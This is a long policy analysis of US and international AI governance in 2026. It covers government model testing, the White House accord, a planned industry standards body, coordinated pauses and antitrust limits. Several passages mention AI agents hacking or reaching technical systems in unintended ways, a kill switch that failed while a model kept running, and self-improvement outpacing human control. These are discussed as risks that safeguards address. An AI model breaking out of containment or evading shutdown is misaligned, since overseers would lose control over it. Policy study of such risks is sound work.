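The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, does the testing. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with it from 2024. In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

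CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a copy of the government's press release, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The government presented the tests as a way to encourage voluntary improvements and claimed no power to delay a launch.

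The centre is also short of money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has run the centre since. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could suppress awkward findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding.

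In an assurance game, government tests could help companies coordinate by giving each one confidence in its rivals' safeguards. The loss of published results removes that benefit, because other companies can't see a confidential report to one developer.

Trump extended the voluntary approach on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This resembles the staged access that Anthropic had arranged for Mythos Preview, with the government added as the first recipient.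 But the threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology. The order also rules out using the procedure to require a licence or permit to release a model.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the administration postponed the signing amid industry complaints about overregulation, and the final version used the shorter period.

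On August 4, officials went through the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Those present agreed to it, but the administration did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that it was still secret. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither condition is clearly defined. Developers would submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

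That last condition could be the most demanding part of the framework, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. If a company had to restrict its own staff's use of a model for a month, it would lose some of the benefit of having built the model first. However, a company can avoid the restriction by not submitting the model.

### Three designs for a regulator

Government testing did not give developers a common set of rules, and in mid-2026 leaders of three companies favoured different ways of creating one. Google and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wanted a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration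 (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

The first three rows of the table describe those existing institutions, and an AI version of any of them could work differently. The last two rows cover what the developers have since planned or signed.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who tests or inspects | Who can block a product | Who pays |
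|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with approval from a federal regulator for most rules | FINRA's examiners | FINRA can suspend or expel firms and brokers | Member firms |
| FAA | The agency | Manufacturers, under the agency's supervision | The agency, by withholding a certificate | Mostly taxes on air travel |
| IAEA | The agency and its member states | International inspectors | National governments; the agency can report a state to the UN Security Council | Member states |
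| Planned AI standards body | The body, which three developers are setting up | Probably outside auditors that it certifies | Not announced | Not announced |
| White House accord | Each company, with joint meetings on standards | An internal team and an outside auditor | Only the company itself | The company |

The FAA model is the only one of the three that requires a new design to pass an official examination before it enters service. This would prevent free-riding most reliably, because a developer could not gain by skipping a required safeguard. But an aircraft inspector compares a design with detailed standards that engineers have refined over decades. For a new AI threat, an agency would have to decide which tests to require while researchers were still arguing about what the tests measured. It could block harmless AI models or approve dangerous ones.

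A self-regulatory body can draw on the developers' own specialists and revise its rules more quickly. But those specialists work for the companies the rules would bind, which is why a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Altman's proposal has the advantage of reaching foreign developers, but only if their governments agree to take part. Even then, each government would need its own way to stop an AI model, so an international forum would add to national regulation without replacing it.

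### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the plan as modelled on the American regulator of brokers. Choosing this design did not necessarily mean that Amodei and Altman had abandoned their own, since a self-regulatory body is the only one of the three designs that companies can start without new legislation or a treaty.

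Most other details rest on unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) said the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Later reports said the body would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan had not verified the original report and noted that the body's enforcement powers remained unclear. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

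According to The Information's sources, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses its business. A developer that left the AI body, or never joined, could keep selling models without being bound by its rules. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if others penalized it, for example if insurers charged non-members more or government agencies bought only from members.

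Certifying auditors could be useful even without such powers. When a developer can choose any auditor, one that insists on talking to staff and publishing unfavorable findings may lose the work to one that does not. Setting minimum conditions for every certified auditor would limit that competition. In the autumn, METR accepted much narrower terms from OpenAI than from Anthropic, which a common rule might have prevented. But the audited companies would found the body that decides who may audit them, so how strict the conditions are would depend on who sits on its board. The companies have not announced the board's members.

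### What the six companies signed

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra led Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson to call a meeting of AI leaders. On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, although xAI signed without being a member.

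Each company promised four layers of control, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
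2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

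Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

The outside auditor, though independent, assesses only whether each company's controls operate as that company intended. Suppose one developer commits to checking 5% of its agents' actions for signs of hacking and another commits to checking all of them. Both pass if they do what they planned, although the first could miss most break-ins. Auditors could compare the two only if the companies agreed on a minimum, and the accord leaves that to their future meetings.

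### The dates set in December

On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, attending on its behalf. CNA listed the dates they settled on:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls against unexpected access to technical systems |
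| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for their minimum standards. The board committees are to review compliance by that same deadline, so at their first meetings they can confirm that their company has written its rules and appointed people, but they will have little evidence of how well the rules work. The White House said that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, which leaves room for delay.

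Even so, the deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check. In January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each company which auditor it hired. Anthropic and OpenAI had already invited evaluators in, so the first deadline requires little new of them. The actions of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI will be better evidence of whether the accord changes anything.

### The Paris declaration and state audit laws

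On November 9, a partly different group of seven companies signed a declaration with several governments at a remote meeting called by French president Emmanuel Macron. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Libnanews, 2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and the declaration remains open to others.

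The directory would fill a gap in the White House accord, under which auditors and internal teams report to a board committee and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. The promise about interruption also addresses a real weakness. On September 20, according to Fladgate, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The promise means little unless somebody tests the switch, because a company can truthfully claim to have one it has never tested under such conditions.

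The declaration may be hard to turn into a common standard. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Mistral's signature adds a leading European developer to the group, but Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

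American states have gone further than the federal government in making such duties compulsory. Bills in Congress that would require audits have not become law. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents but not to undergo audits. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

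These laws could give voluntary promises some legal force. If a developer wrote the controls it agreed to in the White House accord into its California framework, state law would require it to follow them. An auditor in Illinois could then check compliance every year, if that state's law covered the same controls. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The state's decision about how much detail to accept in a framework could have such an effect.

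### Capture by the largest companies

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", with leading companies making it harder for others to compete. Smaller developers raised a similar concern with Nolan about the secret testing framework, which only a handful of companies had discussed with officials.

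Rules can favour large firms even when everyone involved in writing them acts in good faith. Suppose audits, monitoring and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. The leading developers might also write tests around the dangers they already know how to handle, or require safeguards that only a company with its own data centres can provide.

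The usual reply is that nobody else knows enough to write the rules. This is fairly persuasive while the government's own testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director. Standards could also apply only above a certain level of ability, which would spare most small companies. Outside experts can also take part without controlling the process. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements.

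The need for the companies' knowledge justifies giving them a part in writing the rules, but not letting them approve the rules as well. The original plan for federal oversight suggests that the three companies once accepted this. Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the White House framework a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan, who wants stronger oversight, argued that it belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it. Publishing the framework's definitions would answer part of both complaints without revealing the classified tests.

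### Open-weight and foreign developers

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the testing framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan describes fears that the exemption might help companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, and opposite fears that it might harm them, because customers may prefer models with the government's approval. The framework also leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that most worry officials in Washington. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord.

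How much it matters that some companies haven't signed depends on the threat. Unfiltered open-weight models undermine other companies' biological filters. But if OpenAI properly contains the agents it tests, it prevents its own break-ins and makes Hugging Face safer, whether or not Moonshot does the same. The accord's promise to stop models from accessing outside systems is therefore useful even with only six signatories, while the value of its promises about biological and chemical threats depends more on which companies haven't signed.

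Defenders of the exemption can also point out that a 30-day review makes little sense for a foreign company that would never submit its model, but this doesn't explain why an American developer should avoid review by publishing its weights. The developer has more reason to check a model before publishing its weights, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

### Promises without penalties

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and others said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. In the free-riding game, the penalty for a breach had to be larger than 1 if every breach was detected, and larger than 2.5 if an auditor detected only 40% of them. Neither the accord nor the announced terms of the Paris declaration include any penalty, so a company that breaks its commitments risks mainly embarrassment.

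Embarrassment can hurt a company that is trying to win business customers or raise money. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against firms that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit would risk legal action. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt several of the promised controls, such as a lower risk of lawsuits.

The replies are weakest when compliance means falling behind a rival, as when an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is responsible for ensuring that the company repairs the fault. But the company has not promised to delay the launch until the fault is repaired, and no outsider can make it wait. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the power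 to stop among the gaps in regulation, along with statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims. The accord provides some independent verification, but not statutory access or the power to stop.

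## Agreeing to slow down, and the limits set by competition law

The six companies that signed the White House accord did not promise to stop work on a dangerous model, but several of them spent much of 2026 discussing whether the whole industry should develop AI more slowly. They were responding to a threat inside their own laboratories, where AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this process, and that it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

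Developers need time to test safeguards, and faster research leaves them less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, if testers need three months to examine a model, developers will have models that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long by the time the testers finish.

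Self-improvement could also shorten the time between models. In an invented example, a company needs 180 days to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 30%. The second model then takes 126 days and the fifth only 43. If this continued indefinitely, all later models combined would take about another 100 days. Real development would not keep accelerating like this, because training runs and experiments take time that better software cannot remove. But testers who need three months for each model would start to fall behind at about the third.

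Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement. According to Felstead, Anthropic also concedes that current trends might level off. METR's November report on the acceleration led many people to predict earlier dates, though thezvi, in *AI #194*, thought some had moved their forecasts too far.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities and stop training and deploying any model that fails. Other developers would then stop work on similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use and hold back related research. They would all resume only after the ability had been investigated, safeguards added and set safety thresholds met.

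A failed test triggers this kind of pause. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had instead published a letter calling for an immediate six-month halt to large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which depend on different things to hold.

| Version | How the pause works | What it needs in order to hold |
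|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each developer decides for itself | The public has to learn of the failed test, and developers have to fear its reaction |
| Mutual agreement | Developers agree beforehand to pause under set conditions | Precise triggers, a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it |
| Common auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | The leading developers have to hire the same auditor and give it enough access |
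| Legal duty | The law requires tests, and a pause after a failure | A competent regulator with authority over the developers that matter |

Public pressure works badly if a company can hide a failed test. Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. A shared auditor makes warnings more reliable, because a standard clause in each contract could allow the auditor to notify all its other customers.

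A developer that must pause alone after finding a danger has a reason not to look very hard. A shared pause weakens that reason, because the developer loses less if its rivals must stop too. But sharing pauses also means that one developer's false alarm stops all of them. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a model in a given round of tests, each one's chance of an unnecessary pause rises from 5% to about 23%.

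Alaga and Schuett also do not propose a threshold for failure or a measure of which models are similar, both of which are difficult to define. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts could agree with that statement while disagreeing about what is sufficient. In a real pause, a developer with a valuable training run under way would have a strong reason to argue that its model was different.

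### From a conditional offer to a six-week delay

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement. As Felstead quotes it, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer fits an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Anthropic repeated its objection to pausing alone and argued that a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part, and rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

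In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easy because it committed them to nothing. But the letter did show managers that many of their staff wanted the option to slow down.

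On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. The article also reports that Amodei compared an international speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and called such a limit just at the edge of the possible.

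Altman agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from public release. Withholding release is a much weaker measure against AI self-improvement than slowing research, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

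Anthropic went further in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of November 30, still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but described several steps the company had taken alone. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

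| Date and company | What it committed to alone | What it made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| June, Anthropic | Organising talks on coordination | A slowdown or pause, if others near the frontier verifiably joined |
| September 12, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Limits on progress, which needed other companies and government support |
| September 12, OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Altman endorsed pacing in general terms |
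| November 30, Anthropic | The six-week delay; a 14-day wait before new models help with research; a hold on general release of new frontier models until it detects misuse better | A longer wait and compulsory safety thresholds for all developers, which needed legislation |

The 14-day wait applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that period. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

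In the earlier example, if all work stops during a 60-day wait, the first generation takes 240 days instead of 180, an increase of a third, while the fifth takes 103 instead of 43, more than twice as long. A fixed wait therefore slows runaway development much more than ordinary development. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. An outsider would also have to check that nobody had described ordinary research as safety work.

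A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. UA.News describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would have no effect until someone chose a measure and a number. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI also published its base models' perplexity over time and suggested it as a metric for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is simple to compute, but it depends on the text used and describes the model before reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its agents much more capable through later training.

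### Why a joint pause is riskier than joint testing

American companies that want to pause together have to deal with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and naked limits on output, as illegal *per se*, and a company cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

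A pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. When the same companies test one another's models or share jailbreaks, each still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The first carries much more legal risk, even if both have the same purpose. The firm notes that Amodei's second step could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, and that each would raise separate antitrust questions.

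Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's versions of a pause. A company that pauses on its own under public pressure runs little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. A common auditor is easier to defend, since each company signs a separate contract, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal duty to pause largely removes the risk, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring.

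Companies are more likely to keep to a pause if it includes firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating, but these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Safety is an uncertain defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

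Developers could respond that the engineers' customers were at least able to choose a more careful engineer, while most people whom a runaway AI system might harm never bought anything from its maker. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. Developers could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case on college football broadcasts. The Court called limits on output ordinarily illegal *per se*, but applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restrictions. It still struck down the broadcast restrictions. AI companies would find it harder to argue that their product needs an agreement, since they have been selling it without one.

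European law has a similar prohibition and a clearer route to an exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. A short pause tied to a specific danger might meet the first three conditions, but one that covered every leading developer could fail the fourth. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, an AI pause would aim to increase safety. But the case shows that the Commission will punish agreements about the pace of technology even without price fixing, and an American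 waiver would not prevent it from doing so.

### A lawsuit built from public statements

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down independently for safety. They want a court order against joint limits on development, computing power or release dates.

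According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, so that the companies made the agreement "in public". The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government might need to grant a waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

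The obvious weakness in the case is the evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and competitors who act alike or praise the same idea have not necessarily made one. None of the September statements named a date, a quantity or a model, and the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it points to private talks that a court could order the companies to describe.

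Even a weak case can make lawyers cautious. Plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million and the award would be $720 million. That is less than 1% of the $81.3 billion that UA.News says Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. The companies might worry more about years of litigation and the exposure of internal records. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

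### Guidance, letters, exemptions and mandates

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked that the guidelines allow for AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. In a November 2025 paper, Felstead had argued more generally that antitrust policy could accommodate safety cooperation without abandoning its core principles. Guidance would show companies how officials read the law, but judges and private plaintiffs could still read it differently.

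A company can get more specific guidance by describing its plan to the Justice Department and requesting a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This suits a defined project such as a common auditor, because the department can examine the contract. The letter does not protect the company from lawsuits by subscribers or states. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers partial protection. It guarantees that qualifying joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face only single damages instead of triple. But the act was written to encourage research, so an agreement to do less of it fits poorly. Miller nevertheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give companies more room for collective safety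 work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

thezvi, in *AI #188*, interpreted the White House accord as permission for the developers to meet and agree on safety standards. Companies would be unwise to treat it as legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, since Congress had not authorised it.

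Amodei asked for a stronger but narrow measure, a waiver "for certain kinds of safety conversations". This would make it safer to discuss a pause, but a binding limit on training would need a broader exemption. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted even the narrow version, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, because an exemption that let rivals discuss training schedules would also let them discuss when to launch products, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

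A government mandate avoids the antitrust problem, which is why Felstead considers it the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If a statute sets the threshold and the length of the wait, companies don't have to negotiate them with one another. It would also bind a developer that refused to cooperate. By November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation of this kind. The drawback is that laws take a long time to pass. For that reason, he had argued in September that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Voluntary standards bring back the antitrust problem until Congress passes a law.

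### Leaders at home and rivals abroad

Critics of pacing often describe it as a cartel of the leading companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic voluntarily accepted a burden and then asked governments to impose it on everyone else, a familiar way of raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects expensive rules to crush new companies before they can grow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected instead that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the power to stop it.

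The objection fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators carry fixed costs that favour large companies. A waiting period would mostly affect a company whose models already do much of its research, and would hardly affect a start-up that buys access to other companies' models. A full halt, by contrast, would keep companies in their current positions and so protect whichever was first.

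Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can restrain themselves at all, and remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Altman, by contrast, told Fortune that an OpenAI listing in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns (International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who can rely on serious government penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection by letting regulators block a dangerous release.

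The objection that foreign competitors would not wait is harder to answer. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei himself estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If developers produced two generations of models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days each time, they would give up four to six months a year to a competitor that did not wait.

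Amodei responds by proposing to preserve the lead through tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft and distillation. These measures might gain enough time to make up for the delay, but they make Chinese cooperation less likely. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Beijing and Washington agreed in September to hold talks on AI, so there is some hope of cooperation, but neither government has accepted a limit on the speed of development.

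Other critics consider pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid arguments about how many days are enough, but legislators would need a test for whether a system is uncontrollable. They would also face the same competition from abroad.

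### Whether the law or commercial interest holds companies back

Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, so the delays companies adopt alone show how much delay they consider commercially acceptable. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but it is willing to accept one about four to six times as long if its rivals must accept it too. Caution about an untried rule may explain part of the difference, but competition is the more plausible explanation.

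Even the voluntary delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when pretraining was originally due to start, and only Anthropic will decide when it does. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October 26 share prospectus. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were due to buy them that day. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal trouble, but the disclosure also suggests that the company could withstand a six-week delay.

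OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked without an antitrust exemption, and no antitrust rule required Google to keep releasing models through the autumn. This suggests that commercial interest constrained the companies more than competition law did in 2026. The evidence is incomplete, though, because outsiders don't know which agreements the companies' lawyers advised them not to propose.

Competition law matters most to Anthropic's June offer to pause if others verifiably did. A company that means such an offer needs a binding agreement before it can safely act, and binding agreements carry the greatest legal risk. Developers could find out fairly inexpensively how much of the obstacle is legal by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a common auditor. If the department approved the plan and the companies still did not sign, antitrust law would no longer explain their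 refusal.

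## How other industries built shared safety measures

Competitors in other industries agreed on common safety measures long before AI developers did, with mixed results. American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants, and their reactors became much more reliable. Chemical companies wrote a detailed code of conduct, but the companies that adopted it cut their pollution no faster than the others.

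Nash, who studied environmental codes at American trade associations, points out that a company can often benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it, so it is puzzling that any association would impose duties on its members. Such codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments consider inherently unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

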